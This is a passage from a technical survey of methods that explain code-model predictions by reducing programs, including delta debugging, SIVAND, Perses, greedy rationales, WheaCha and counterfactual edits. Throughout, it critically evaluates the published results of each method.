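Deleting one token at a time would work, but it is slow when most of the program is irrelevant. Delta debugging tries large deletions first:

1. Split the program into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Query the model on each part alone. If one part still yields the prediction, discard the rest and return to step 1 with that part.
3. Otherwise, query the model on each complement, which is the program without one of the parts. If a complement yields the prediction, continue with it and lower n by one, but not below 2.
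4. If no part or complement works, double n, up to one part per token, and try again.
5. Stop when each part is a single token and no query succeeds.

Suppose the both-cue model receives the following eight tokens, with the call `read` as cue A and the variable name `buf` as cue B:

```
read ( ) ; x = buf ;
```

The algorithm skips any selection that it has already tried.

| Parts | What it tries | New queries | Program afterwards |
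|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | each half alone: both fail | 2 | unchanged |
| 4 | each pair of tokens alone: all fail | 4 | unchanged |
| 4 | leaving out `read (` fails, leaving out `) ;` works | 2 | `read ( x = buf ;` |
| 3 | leaving out `x =` works | 1 | `read ( buf ;` |
| 4 | each token alone fails, leaving out `read` fails, leaving out `(` works | 6 | `read buf ;` |
| 3 | leaving out `buf` fails, leaving out `;` works | 2 | `read buf` |
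| 2 | it has already tried both tokens alone, so it stops | 0 | `read buf` |

The algorithm returns both cues after 17 queries, compared with 256 for an exhaustive search. Neither half of the program contained both cues, so the algorithm made all its reductions by testing complements.

The either-cue model predicts the label from the first half alone, then from `read (`, and then from `read`. The algorithm stops after these three queries and reports cue A. If it had tested the right-hand part first each time, it would have reported `buf`, which is cue B. Both answers are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the other exists.

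Delta debugging needs up to k² + 3k queries for k tokens, or 88 queries for eight tokens, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). Newer variants estimate how likely it is that each token can be deleted, which makes the worst-case number of queries proportional to k. *WDD* (2024) describes a variant that tries to remove as many tokens as possible with each test.

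### What 1-minimal guarantees

A reduced program is 1-minimal if deleting any single remaining unit would lose the prediction. Delta debugging guarantees only that the result is 1-minimal. Ideally, it would find the global minimum, the smallest selection of code that yields the prediction, but Zeller and Hildebrandt point out that this could require testing every selection. Even confirming that no smaller selection of the k remaining units yields the prediction takes 2ᵏ − 2 queries, whereas checking for 1-minimality takes k.

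A 1-minimal program can be larger than necessary for two reasons. First, if a model predicts a label from cue A alone or from cues B and C together, the search may delete A and end with B and C, neither of which can then be deleted. Second, it may be possible to delete two units together but not separately. In `( x )`, removing only one bracket leaves code that does not parse, while removing both is harmless. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in programs that must still compile because, as *WDD* notes, the statement that defines a variable cannot be deleted until all the statements that use it have been deleted.

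*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity, unambiguity and consistency as assumptions that would make finding the smallest program straightforward. Code models can violate all three.

Monotonicity means that adding code to a selection that yields the prediction never changes the prediction. If this held, no smaller selection inside a 1-minimal program could yield the prediction. Otherwise, we could add tokens back until only one was missing and still get the prediction, which contradicts 1-minimality. But the work on distractors showed that some tokens lower a model's confidence in its prediction, so adding code can also change the predicted label.

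Unambiguity means that the outcome has a single cause, so if two selections of code both produce the prediction, the code they share must also produce it. The either-cue model breaks this rule because `read` and `buf` each produce the prediction alone but share no code. Consistency means that every test has a definite result, but code2vec cannot make a prediction for a candidate that does not parse.

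### SIVAND

Rabin and colleagues ran SIVAND on code2vec and code2seq for method naming, and on a recurrent network and a transformer for variable misuse. In the `onCreate` example, they let it delete single characters. The original method comes from an Android app:

```
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
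}
```

The name in the signature is the answer that code2vec has to predict, so it is not one of the clues.

| Step | Program that code2vec still names `onCreate` | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole method | 1.0 |
| 13 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte); View(s); }` | 0.98 |
| 15 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` | 0.62 |
| 18 | `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
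| 27 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
| 29 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

Only a call to another method named `onCreate` remains. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the model uses the name in the body as a shortcut and did not need the Android clues or the keyword `super`. The unchanged label supports this conclusion, but the scores fit it less well. The score fell by more than a third when SIVAND removed the last trace of `setContentView` between steps 13 and 15. It later rose from 0.46 to 0.86 as SIVAND deleted more code, which is another failure of monotonicity.

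#### Results on 3,000 programs

The main experiment deleted whole tokens from 1,000 method-naming programs and 2,000 variable-misuse programs, all of which the models had handled correctly. The table gives averages per program. A candidate is usable if it meets the model's input requirements, which for code2vec and code2seq means it must parse.

| Model | Removable tokens deleted | Candidates tried | Usable | Kept the prediction | Time |
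|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 62.4% | 351 | 37.0 | 33.8 | 106 s |
| code2seq | 61.2% | 355 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 59 s |
| Recurrent network | 93.6% | 237 | 43.5 | 30.6 | 3.7 s |
| Transformer | 89.4% | 241 | 47.0 | 29.6 | 3.0 s |

The percentages for the two tasks are hard to compare. In variable misuse, SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable, because each is a possible answer, and the percentage covers only the other tokens. So the recurrent network needed almost nothing except the variables. In method naming, the program had to keep enough syntax to parse, and that amount is difficult to calculate.

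For code2vec, the search rejected about 314 of 351 candidates because they failed to parse, and only about three because they changed the prediction. Many tokens in the reduced programs may therefore remain because deleting them would have broken the syntax, so it will often be wrong to assume that the model used every remaining bracket or keyword.

Parsing also explains most of the difference in time. For method naming, SIVAND had to parse and preprocess each candidate before querying the model, while the variable-misuse models accept any sequence of tokens. Deleting characters instead of tokens removed a further 10–20% of the text but took much longer, so Rabin and colleagues tried it on only about 500 programs.

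Programs with wrong predictions shrank about as much as those with correct ones, by 64.8% compared with 62.9% on average across the models. (These averages are lower than the table suggests, probably because they include all tokens and not only the removable ones.) A developer therefore cannot use the size of the reduced program as a sign that the prediction is wrong.

Reduction can reveal differences between models that make the same prediction. One Python function passed the variable `mtime` in a call that needed `name`. A recurrent network and a transformer both found the bug. The recurrent network's reduced program kept mainly the faulty call, while the transformer's kept the later assignment to `mtime`, which looks odd after the variable has been used. This difference fits their designs, since recurrent networks rely more on nearby tokens.

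Rabin and colleagues infer from such results that the models make little use of a function's overall structure. But a fragment that is enough on its own to produce the prediction may be unnecessary in the full program, like the log message in the `addItem` method. The researchers acknowledge that SIVAND works best when a prediction depends on a few separate tokens. If a model relied on the number of lines in a function, SIVAND could delete very little, and the remaining code would not show why the model made its prediction.

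### Following the grammar

Most candidates fail to parse, so one improvement is to generate only candidates that parse. *Extending Hierarchical Delta Debugging with Hoisting* (2021) describes hierarchical delta debugging, which runs the algorithm on one level of the syntax tree at a time, from the root down. Deleting a node near the root also deletes everything below it, so the algorithm can remove a whole loop in a single test.

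Perses, a tool that Sun and others published in 2018, goes further by using the grammar of the programming language. It parses the program into a tree, visits the nodes, and deletes one only if the program remains grammatical and the test still succeeds. One deletion can make another possible, so Perses repeats this until it can delete nothing more. The result is "1-tree-minimal", meaning that removing any one of the remaining nodes would either break the syntax or fail the test.

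*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) combined Perses with SIVAND and compared the result, SIVAND-Perses, with the original SIVAND on 350 Java methods.

| | SIVAND | SIVAND-Perses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that parse | about 10% | 100% |
| Reduction steps, most methods | about 20 | about 5 |
| Reduction steps, methods of around 100 lines | more than 50 | about 5 |
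| Time, methods of around 100 lines | about 17 minutes | about 8 minutes |

SIVAND-Perses also deleted about 20% more tokens on average. The gain was around 30% for long methods and 5% for methods with rare names. Following the grammar should give smaller programs, because deleting a subtree can remove both brackets of a pair at once, while token-by-token deletion can't remove them separately.

These times are uncertain for two reasons. Rabin and colleagues left out the time spent loading the model, which users would have to wait for. Perses reloads the model at every step, while the original SIVAND loads it once. The original SIVAND also sometimes got stuck when several parts of the program preserved the prediction, so the researchers used a timer to force it on to the next step.

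The choice of unit can change the explanation itself. Rabin (2022), in *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models*, gives a method that sets a configuration property and then calls `Main.main(args)`. code2seq correctly names it `main`, and it gives the same name to all three reduced versions:

| Unit of deletion | Reduced program |
|---|---|
| Character | `d f(Sg[]r){y(C,"");Main(ar);}` |
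| Token | `void f(String[]args){("");(args);}` |
| Syntax-tree node | `void f(String args) { }` |

The first version suggests that the model relied on the call to `Main`, the second that it relied on the name `args`, and the third that the signature was enough. Here, code2seq behaves like the either-cue model. Any of several sets of clues is enough for its prediction, and each run of the reducer finds only one of them.

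#### Features that recur across programs

A token that survives in many reduced programs is better evidence of what the model relies on than a token in a single reduced program, which may be there only because of the search order. Rabin and colleagues reduced correctly predicted methods with the ten most common names, and called a token a key feature of a name if it appeared in at least half of that name's reduced programs. SIVAND left 324 candidate tokens across the ten names, of which 52 were key features. SIVAND-Perses left 238, of which 47 were key features, so it removed many incidental tokens but kept most of the recurring ones.

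| Method name | Key features for code2vec | Key features for code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| `equals` | `boolean`, `Object`, `return`, `o`, `obj` | `boolean`, `Object`, `Override`, `o`, `obj` |
| `main` | `void`, `String`, `args`, `System`, `Exception` | `void`, `String`, `args` |
| `init` | `void`, `throws`, `ServletException` | `void` |
| `get` | `T`, `throw`, `key`, `return` | none |

The features of `equals` and `main` make sense to a Java programmer, since those methods nearly always have the same signature. `void` is much less informative. For code2seq, it is the only key feature of `init`, but it is also a key feature of `main`, `run` and `onCreate`, so it can't distinguish these methods from one another. It may survive because Java's grammar requires a return type, so Perses can't delete it. A better definition of a key feature would compare how often a token survives for one name with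 how often it survives for the others.

To test the key features, Rabin and colleagues went back to the full programs and renamed one variable at a time to `var`. Renaming a key variable found by SIVAND-Perses changed code2vec's prediction in 18.1% of cases, compared with 10.7% for all variables. For code2seq, the figures were 37.9% and 14.1%. Key features therefore influence predictions more than the average variable does, but most predictions stayed the same when a key variable was renamed. In the reduced programs, renaming changed 46.6% of code2vec's predictions and 65.0% of code2seq's, as we would expect after SIVAND-Perses has deleted the other clues.

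### DietCode: pruning without testing each prediction

DietCode shortens programs much faster, but for a different purpose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, wanted to make CodeBERT cheaper to run, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the input's length. They first ran CodeBERT over a large collection of code and recorded the average attention weight of each token and of 21 kinds of statement, such as method signatures and `return` statements. To shorten a new program, DietCode looks up these stored weights and proceeds in two stages:

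1. It selects the statements with the highest total weight that fit within a limit slightly above the target length. This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size.
2. It deletes the tokens with the lowest weights from the least important remaining statements until the program reaches the target length.

In one example, a method that reads a file shrank from 118 tokens to 77 in the first stage and to 60 in the second. DietCode never queries the model about the program it is shortening.

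Zhang and colleagues cut inputs from 200 tokens to 120, which reduced computation by 40%. They scored code search by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct result always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For Java, CodeBERT's score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. SIVAND took 104 minutes to process 50 Java functions, and they estimate that it would need more than 30,000 hours to process the same data.

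These results are useful for efficiency but explain little about why CodeBERT made a particular prediction. DietCode does not check that the prediction stays the same, and it gives a token the same stored weight regardless of the surrounding code. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the model on shortened programs, so the scores of 0.71 and 0.74 come from different models. Deleting tokens at random still gave a score of 0.68. Most of the performance remained because code is redundant, and choosing tokens by attention added only 0.03.

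### Greedy rationalization: adding tokens until the prediction returns

The search can also run in the opposite direction, from an empty input upward. This suits language models, which often need only a small part of a long context for each token they generate. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for a rationale, the smallest selection S of the context from which the model predicts the same next token, ŷ, as it does from the whole context:

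minimize |S| subject to argmax p(y | S) = ŷ

where "argmax" picks the token y with the highest probability. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximation, greedy rationalization, works as follows:

1. Start with no tokens.
2. Try adding each remaining token of the context and record the probability of ŷ.
3. Keep the token that gives ŷ the highest probability.
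4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ŷ is the model's top prediction.

Suppose the model predicted "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13 and adding "The" gives it 0.04, so the algorithm keeps "loud". Finding a rationale of m tokens in a context of t tokens takes about m × t queries, most of them on very short inputs.

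For the either-cue model, the algorithm adds one cue and stops. For the both-cue model, no single token raises the score above 0, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the algorithm breaks ties from the right in `read ( ) ; x = buf ;`, it adds the final semicolon, then `buf`, then `read`. The semicolon stays in the rationale because the algorithm never removes anything. Greedy rationales therefore may not be 1-minimal, although a round of single deletions at the end would fix this. Real models rarely produce exact ties, but their scores can still give little guidance when cues work only in combination.

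#### Why the model may need extra training

A language model learns from complete contexts, so a few isolated tokens with gaps between them are out of distribution. Strictly, its prediction from an incomplete context should average over everything the missing tokens could have been. This average is impossible to calculate for long contexts, so greedy rationalization feeds the model the incomplete context and uses its output directly.

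Vafa and colleagues show that a model can predict badly from fragments. When GPT-2 receives only the word "the" at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. They therefore trained the model further on contexts with random words deleted, so that it learned to predict sensibly from fragments. This did not hurt its performance on complete text.

The extra training removes one source of error, but the rationale now describes the retrained model, which could perform as well as the original while relying on different words. Training also requires access to the model's weights, so the full method can't be used on closed models.

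Vafa and colleagues compared greedy rationales with the shortest possible ones in 40 cases small enough for an exhaustive search. The greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest. Rationales built by adding words in order of attention or gradients until the prediction returned were at least 2.6 times as long as the shortest. The prompts also contained an irrelevant sentence. Only 43% of greedy rationales avoided it completely, but no other method exceeded 13%.

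### CodeQ: combining thousands of rationales

A list of tokens for each generated token soon becomes unreadable. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) present CodeQ, which groups the tokens in greedy rationales into categories such as loops, conditionals, punctuation and identifiers, then counts them across many programs. They applied CodeQ mainly to codeparrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters, after training the model further on incomplete inputs. They generated 30 outputs for each of 400 prompts, or 12,000 in total.

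Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax much more than on program logic. For prompts with a function's signature and part of its body, each round of outputs produced about 69,000 rationale tokens in a category called "structural", compared with 328 for conditionals and 261 for loops. But these counts don't adjust for how often each category occurs in the prompts. Programs contain few loop keywords, so the model may use loop tokens rarely because they are rare in its input. CodeQ also records a probability for each rationale token, and the median probabilities reverse the order. They were 0.092 for loops and 0.070 for conditionals, but 0.064 for structural tokens and 0.058 for punctuation.

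Khati and colleagues also argue that grouping tokens extracts a clear signal from noise, because it roughly halves the entropy of the rationales, a measure of their unpredictability. But merging outcomes into fewer categories never raises entropy and usually lowers it, even if the categories are meaningless. Comparing the programming categories with random categories of the same sizes would show whether they lower entropy more than arbitrary grouping does.

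Thirty-seven researchers and students marked the tokens they thought were responsible for parts of ten outputs. Khati and colleagues compared these choices with the rationales using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was only 0.074 for Python completion and 0.306 for Java tests, which a second model had generated. When participants saw CodeQ's explanations, 89% agreed that the explanations could be useful for fine-tuning a model, but only 52% found the diagrams for code completion easy to read.

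Khati and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a gap between human and machine reasoning. That may be right, but eight of the ten outputs contained errors, and people may well disagree about which token is responsible for a mistake. We would need to know how closely the participants agreed to judge whether 0.074 is unusually low. A prediction can also have several sufficient sets of tokens, and the greedy algorithm reports only one. For the either-cue model, if a participant marked cue B and the rationale contained cue A, the similarity would be 0 even though both explanations are correct.

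## Finding code that is both sufficient and necessary for a prediction

A reducer could explain the prediction `addItem` by returning the log statement, which is sufficient for that name but not necessary. The WheaCha method avoids such answers by looking for code that is both sufficient and necessary. Its name combines "wheat", the code that accounts for the prediction, and "chaff", the rest of the program. *Demystifying Code Summarization Models* (Wang, Gao and Wang, 2021) describes an early version, and later versions cover more models and change some of the definitions.

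### The question that reduction answers

The log statement does not expose a fault in SIVAND. Rabin and colleagues promise only a 1-minimal program with the same prediction, and a program made from the log statement can fit that description. Sufficiency and necessity are also closely connected. Removing everything outside S leaves S, so:

S is sufficient exactly when P∖S is not necessary.

A reducer shows that the model makes the same prediction when all of the deleted code is removed at once, but not whether it would still do so without the remaining code, S. WheaCha tests this with one more query, on the program with only S removed.

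Testing sufficiency alone is enough for some purposes, such as shortening a model's input, but a developer who wants to know which line led to a prediction also needs the second query, which tests necessity. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) tests only sufficiency, to measure how much recent text a language model needs to predict the next token. It looks for the smallest number of final tokens from which the model's top prediction is correct and its confidence reaches a set threshold. The threshold is a useful addition, since WheaCha accepts any fragment that yields the right label, however low its score.

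### The four conditions

The wheat of a program P is a piece of code S that meets four conditions:

1. **Part of the program.** Every token of S comes from P.
2. **Sufficient.** M(S) = M(P).
3. **Necessary.** M(P∖S) ≠ M(P).
4. **Minimum.** No smaller piece of code meets the first three conditions.

In the early version, condition 4 required only that no smaller part of S could replace it. The later version requires S to have the fewest tokens of any candidate in the program. Suppose a model predicts a label from cues A and B together, or from A, C and D together. The set {A, C, D} passes the early test because no smaller part of it is sufficient, but only {A, B}, which has fewer tokens, passes the later one.

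Even the later definition can give more than one answer. Suppose that cue A alone yields the label, and so do cues B and C together. A is not necessary, because B and C remain after its removal. The smallest sets that are both sufficient and necessary are A with B and A with C. In either set, the second cue is included only because removing it stops B and C from yielding the label together. A reader shown A and B as the wheat might wrongly think the model combines them.

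### When wheat exists

Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that every prediction has wheat. Their proof starts from the whole body of the method, which they say meets the first three conditions. If it is not the smallest piece of code that does, a smaller one exists, and the same reasoning applies to that one. A method has finitely many tokens, so the sequence must end at a smallest piece, which is the wheat.

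The second half of the argument is sound, but the first half relies on the unstated assumption that deleting the whole body changes the prediction. This assumption fails for a model that names every method `get`, including an empty one. No deletion changes that model's prediction, so no part of any method is necessary and no wheat exists.

Real models can also violate the assumption. One of Rabin's reduced programs for `main` had an empty body, so deleting the original method's body would probably not have changed code2seq's prediction.

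The theorem holds if we add the condition that the model gives the emptied method a different label. Wheat can still exist when that condition fails. For example, a vulnerability detector might label as safe both an empty function and a function that checks the length of some data before copying it. The check is necessary if deleting it changes the label to "vulnerable", and sufficient if the detector also labels the check safe when it stands alone. If both hold, the function has wheat. A function that only adds two numbers probably has none, because "safe" is the detector's default label and no deletion would change it.

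### Why deleting code can miss the wheat

The obvious way to find wheat is to keep deleting code as long as what remains is both sufficient and necessary. This works fairly well for a monotone model, one whose prediction doesn't change when code is added. If S is sufficient, so is any selection that contains it. The same is true of necessity, because removing a larger selection leaves even less code to produce the prediction. The earlier argument about 1-minimal programs then applies to both conditions.

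The model in the `addItem` example is not monotone. When Wang and colleagues deleted the statement that adds the item to the list, the model stopped predicting `addItem`, even though the log statement, which is enough by itself to produce that prediction, was still there. Some of the other remaining statements must have changed the prediction.

A variant of the both-cue model shows how this can stall delta debugging. The variant predicts the label if `read` and `buf` are both present and every bracket has a partner. The program is `read ( buf )`.

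| Parts | What delta debugging tries | Why the prediction is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `read (` alone, `buf )` alone | each half lacks a cue |
| 4 | each token alone | at least one cue is missing |
| 4 | leaving out `read`, leaving out `buf` | one cue is missing |
| 4 | leaving out `(`, leaving out `)` | one bracket has no partner |

After ten queries, the algorithm returns the whole program, although `read buf` would have kept the label. It cannot reach `read buf` by removing one token at a time because `read buf )` and `read ( buf` both lose the label. A search that starts with single tokens and then tries pairs would find `read buf` in at most ten queries.

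Wang and colleagues compared their own search, which starts from small fragments, with a simpler one that resembles delta debugging. The simpler search repeatedly removes statements until the remaining code no longer meets both conditions. It found the same wheat for less than 9% of the test methods and larger wheat for the rest. Wang and colleagues explain that the simpler search often deletes the key statement early and then has to keep several others to make up for it.

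If the key statement alone is sufficient, this explanation implies that the model is not monotone, because adding code to the key statement can remove the prediction. The code that the simpler search keeps must be necessary, so the code it deletes must fail to yield the prediction, even though that code includes the key statement.

Wang and colleagues write that the simpler search never found smaller wheat than their own, but their figures for seq-GNN, a model that combines a graph network with a recurrent one, contradict this. On the smallest dataset, the simpler search's wheat averaged 5.3 tokens, compared with 7.7 for theirs.

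### Reduce: finding the statements

HuoYan, the tool that implements WheaCha, works in two stages called Reduce and Mutate. Reduce looks for the fewest statements that are both sufficient and necessary. Here is the `addItem` method with its statements numbered and its name hidden:

```
void f(int position) {
    super.initQueue();                  // 1
    if (position > mItems.size())       // 2
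        return;                         // 3
    mItems.add(position, dummyItem);    // 4
    notifyItemInserted(position);       // 5
    if (debug)                          // 6
        log("Add item;");               // 7
}
```

1. HuoYan turns the method into a flat list of statements. The condition of an `if` or a loop counts as one statement, and the statements inside it count separately.
2. It puts one statement into an otherwise empty method with the original signature and queries the model.
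3. If the prediction is the same, it deletes that statement from the full method and queries the model again. The statement passes if the prediction changes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for all the other single statements. If none passes, it tries every pair, then every group of three, and so on.
5. It stops at the first size for which any group passes, and returns all the groups of that size that pass.

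HuoYan's published walk-through uses code2seq as the model. Statement 1 is not sufficient, and statement 7, the log message, is sufficient but not necessary. Statement 4, `mItems.add(position, dummyItem)`, is both sufficient and necessary, so HuoYan returns it after at least nine queries, seven for sufficiency and at least two for necessity.

HuoYan keeps the signature in place during these tests, so "sufficient" means sufficient together with the signature. The parameters of methods such as `main` reveal the name, but HuoYan cannot detect their contribution because they are present in every test.

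### Mutate: finding the tokens

A statement may contain tokens that the prediction does not need. Mutate goes through the statement's syntax tree from the leaves upward and tries to delete each leaf. If the code no longer meets both conditions, it replaces the leaf with `oov` (out of vocabulary), which stands for a word that was not in the model's training data. If the code still doesn't meet both conditions, it restores the original leaf.

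Replacement can separate the effect of a name from the effect of the syntax around it. Suppose the code has been reduced to `foo.bar`, and removing `.bar` changes the prediction. HuoYan then replaces `bar` to get `foo.oov`. If the original prediction returns, it depended on a field of `foo` but not on the name `bar`. Otherwise, the name mattered.

The technique suits models with a fixed list of words. CodeBERT splits words that aren't in its vocabulary into smaller pieces that are, so a made-up name still gives it some information.

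For statement 4 of `addItem`, Mutate proceeds as follows:

| Change to `mItems.add(position, dummyItem)` | Result |
|---|---|
| delete `mItems` | no longer sufficient |
| replace `mItems` with `oov` | no longer sufficient |
| delete `position` | still sufficient and necessary |
| then delete or replace `dummyItem` | fails |

The wheat is `mItems.add(dummyItem)`. It makes sense to a programmer, but it also contains both words of the predicted name, "add" and "item", as the log message does, so the result doesn't show whether code2seq's prediction depended on the operation or on the words. A separate test suggests that it depended on the words. When Wang and colleagues replaced the name `dummyItem` with `clean` in the full method, code2seq predicted `set`, although the method still added the same object to the same list.

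A name alone is not a valid Java statement, so the early version tests names inside several valid statements. One camera app method handles a message with `switch (message.what)`, and code2seq correctly names it `handleMessage`. To test whether `what` is enough without the `switch`, Wang and colleagues propose putting it in six settings: a `switch`, an `if`, a `for` loop, a `while` loop, the increment `what++` and the call `what()`. The name counts as sufficient only if all six versions yield the same prediction. Otherwise, they might attribute the effect of the surrounding syntax to the name.

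HuoYan does not guarantee condition 4, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its result may not be the minimum. Mutate, like Perses, stops when it cannot remove any single node. Reduce also minimizes the number of statements, but the definition requires the fewest tokens. If the true wheat were three one-word statements, HuoYan would miss it whenever a single longer statement also passed both tests. Such short fragments are also unlike the models' training data, and a later version of the work retrains the models to address this.

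### Wheat in the two toy models

For a program with cues A and B, neither cue alone passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests in either toy model, but the two together do. The wheat is therefore A and B in both models. For the either-cue model, this improves on delta debugging, which reports only whichever cue it reaches first. But a developer who sees only the wheat can't tell whether the prediction requires both cues or either one would be enough.

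HuoYan's queries could show users whether cues are redundant or work together, but it records only that a deletion failed, not which condition failed. When Mutate tries to delete B from the wheat, the deletion fails in both models. In the either-cue model, A is still sufficient but no longer necessary, because B is back in the rest of the program. In the both-cue model, A is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In the `addItem` trace, deleting `mItems` made the statement insufficient, so `mItems` did not merely duplicate another clue in that statement.

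The toy models also show a small gap in the published algorithm, since Reduce never tests all of a method's statements together. If the only statements were `read();` and `x = buf;`, it would test each one separately, neither would pass, and it would return nothing for either model. Testing the whole body last would fix this.

### What the wheat consists of

Wang and colleagues ran HuoYan on the test methods of three collections of Java code, more than 800,000 methods in all. They explained four models that predict method names: code2vec, code2seq, seq-GNN and the extreme summarizer, which reads a method as a sequence of tokens. They also explained the documentation that CodeBERT generates for the same methods.

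They sorted the wheat into three kinds:

- **Lexical.** Each statement in the wheat consists of a single name. For a bubble sort that code2seq or another model names `sort`, the wheat can be just `swapped`, the variable that records whether the last pass changed anything.
- **Syntactic.** At least one statement contains a larger expression. The wheat of a method called `checkDone` was `while (!done) { }`.
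- **Semantic.** The wheat needs at least one graph edge that represents the flow of data or control, such as a link from a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it.

The ranges in the table cover the three collections.

| Model | Median tokens in wheat | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 6–9 | 50–59% | 41–50% | not possible |
| code2seq | 7–8 | 53–56% | 44–47% | not possible |
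| seq-GNN | 5–6 | 64–78% | 22–33% | 0.7–2.7% |
| Extreme summarizer | 6–7 | 61–66% | 34–39% | not possible |
| CodeBERT | 5–8 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The wheat was short for every model. Wang and colleagues write that it never exceeded 15 tokens for the four naming models, although the sample they checked most carefully includes wheat of up to 17. In the version published in 2023, they also study GGNN, a graph network that looks for misused variables, and again find mostly lexical and syntactic wheat.

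The low share of semantic wheat is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the four naming models receive no semantic edges and so could not have had semantic wheat. For seq-GNN, Wang and colleagues remove all semantic edges from the wheat and check whether it still meets both conditions. If it does not, they classify it as semantic and restore only as many edges as it needs to meet them. For one method, `compare`, they had to restore three.

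However, a data-flow edge usually connects two tokens, while a name can pass both tests alone. When a name and a longer data-flow pattern both pass, the search for the smallest wheat selects the name. The figures therefore show that names are often sufficient and necessary for seq-GNN's predictions, but data flow could still have influenced those predictions.

### Checking the wheat by exhaustive search

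HuoYan cannot guarantee that the wheat it finds is the smallest possible, so Wang and colleagues checked 79,208 of its results against every selection of tokens up to the same size. The search took almost three months and found nothing smaller.

They had to choose methods with few tokens or small wheat. At their stated speed of about 10,000 candidates per second on each of 20 graphics processors, three months was enough to check an average of about 20 million candidates per result. A method of 30 tokens has 8.7 million selections of up to eight tokens, and a method of 40 tokens has 100 million. The check therefore supports HuoYan's results for small cases but provides little evidence about long methods with larger wheat, where two separate stages are more likely to miss the minimum. Wang and colleagues later used these 79,208 results as the standard for judging attribution methods.

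### Changing and transplanting the wheat

Sufficiency and necessity are each tested with a single query. Wang and colleagues also tested the wheat inside full programs by using it to attack the models. In one test, they edited the wheat of correctly named methods by renaming variables, swapping operands, reordering statements or substituting an equivalent library call, none of which changed what the methods did. The attack changed code2vec's prediction every time. DAMP, an earlier attack that renames variables, succeeded in 94% of cases. These predictions change so easily that the first result alone does not show that the wheat matters more than other code. Making the same kinds of edits outside the wheat would have tested that.

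The second test is more informative. Wang and colleagues copied the wheat for one name into a method with a different name, under a condition that is never true, so the added code never ran. code2seq correctly named one method `setClassLoader`, but after they inserted

```
if (secure_hash("a") == 0)
    mItems.add(dummyItem);
```

it predicted `addItem`. They tried ten target names with code2vec. For six of them, including `init`, `add` and `run`, the attack always produced the target name. The hardest target was `isEmpty`, for which it succeeded in 57% of cases. The wheat therefore often determined the prediction even when unrelated code surrounded it, which is a stricter test of sufficiency than running the model on the wheat alone.

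### The cost of larger wheat

When HuoYan tested candidates one after another, it took an average of 10 to 22 seconds per method for the four naming models and 26 to 28 seconds for CodeBERT. Wang and colleagues report that it usually needed fewer than ten passes through a naming model, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A method with seven statements has 28 fragments of one or two statements, and Reduce has to test all of them if no single statement passes. Wang and colleagues may have counted each batch of candidates as one pass.

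The search is practical because these models' wheat spans very few statements. For code2seq, Reduce found a one-statement fragment in 40.6% of methods and a two-statement fragment in 58.9%, and no method needed more than three. A method with 40 statements has only 820 fragments of up to two statements, but about 760,000 of up to five. CodeBERT, the largest model tested, has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. If a larger model's predictions depended on many parts of a function, its wheat could be too large for HuoYan to find by testing every combination.

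## Finding the smallest change that reverses a prediction

A counterfactual explanation pairs a small edit with the different prediction that follows. Unlike an explanation that only identifies the code a prediction depended on, it tells a developer what to write instead. Cito and colleagues built a tool at Facebook that searches for such edits. Facebook runs several models on each code change, or "diff", before a colleague reviews it. One predicts whether the diff will slow the software down, another whether the developer's test plan should include a screenshot, and another whether the diff could let untrusted data spread through the program. All three belong to the same family of networks as CodeBERT.

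### One diff, several counterfactuals

Cito and colleagues illustrate the idea with a diff that saves some content and then shows a dialog. It includes this replacement:

```
- $store_handle = await SomethingStore::genStoreHandle($vc);
+ $store_handle = await SomethingStore::genHandle($vc);
```

Suppose a diff replaces a call to `genSimple`, a fast function for the kind of object involved, with a call to `genHandle`, a slower general version. The diff also adds several other lines, any of which could slow the program. If the model predicts a slowdown, the tool reports that it would not have done so had the new line called `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. The developer can start with that call and leave the other new lines alone.

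The same diff has different counterfactuals for different models. Replacing the call `genUIElementToRender`, which displays the dialog, reverses one model's prediction that the test plan needs a screenshot, and replacing the name `content` reverses another model's prediction about untrusted data.

Some reversals require two edits in different places. If a later call to `store` relies on work that `genStoreHandle` used to do, the model may keep predicting a slowdown until both calls change. Delta debugging can find causes in separate parts of the code, although Cito and colleagues suggest it could miss them. For example, it can delete the code between `read` and `buf` and keep both, but it cannot generate replacements for them.

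### Which reversals explain a prediction

Cito and colleagues require a counterfactual explanation to change the prediction, change the correct answer and look natural. Replacing the return value in the diff with `await 5` would not look natural. A search can favor natural code through its choice of replacements, but it has no access to the correct answer for the changed code, so it relies on the model being accurate on natural code.

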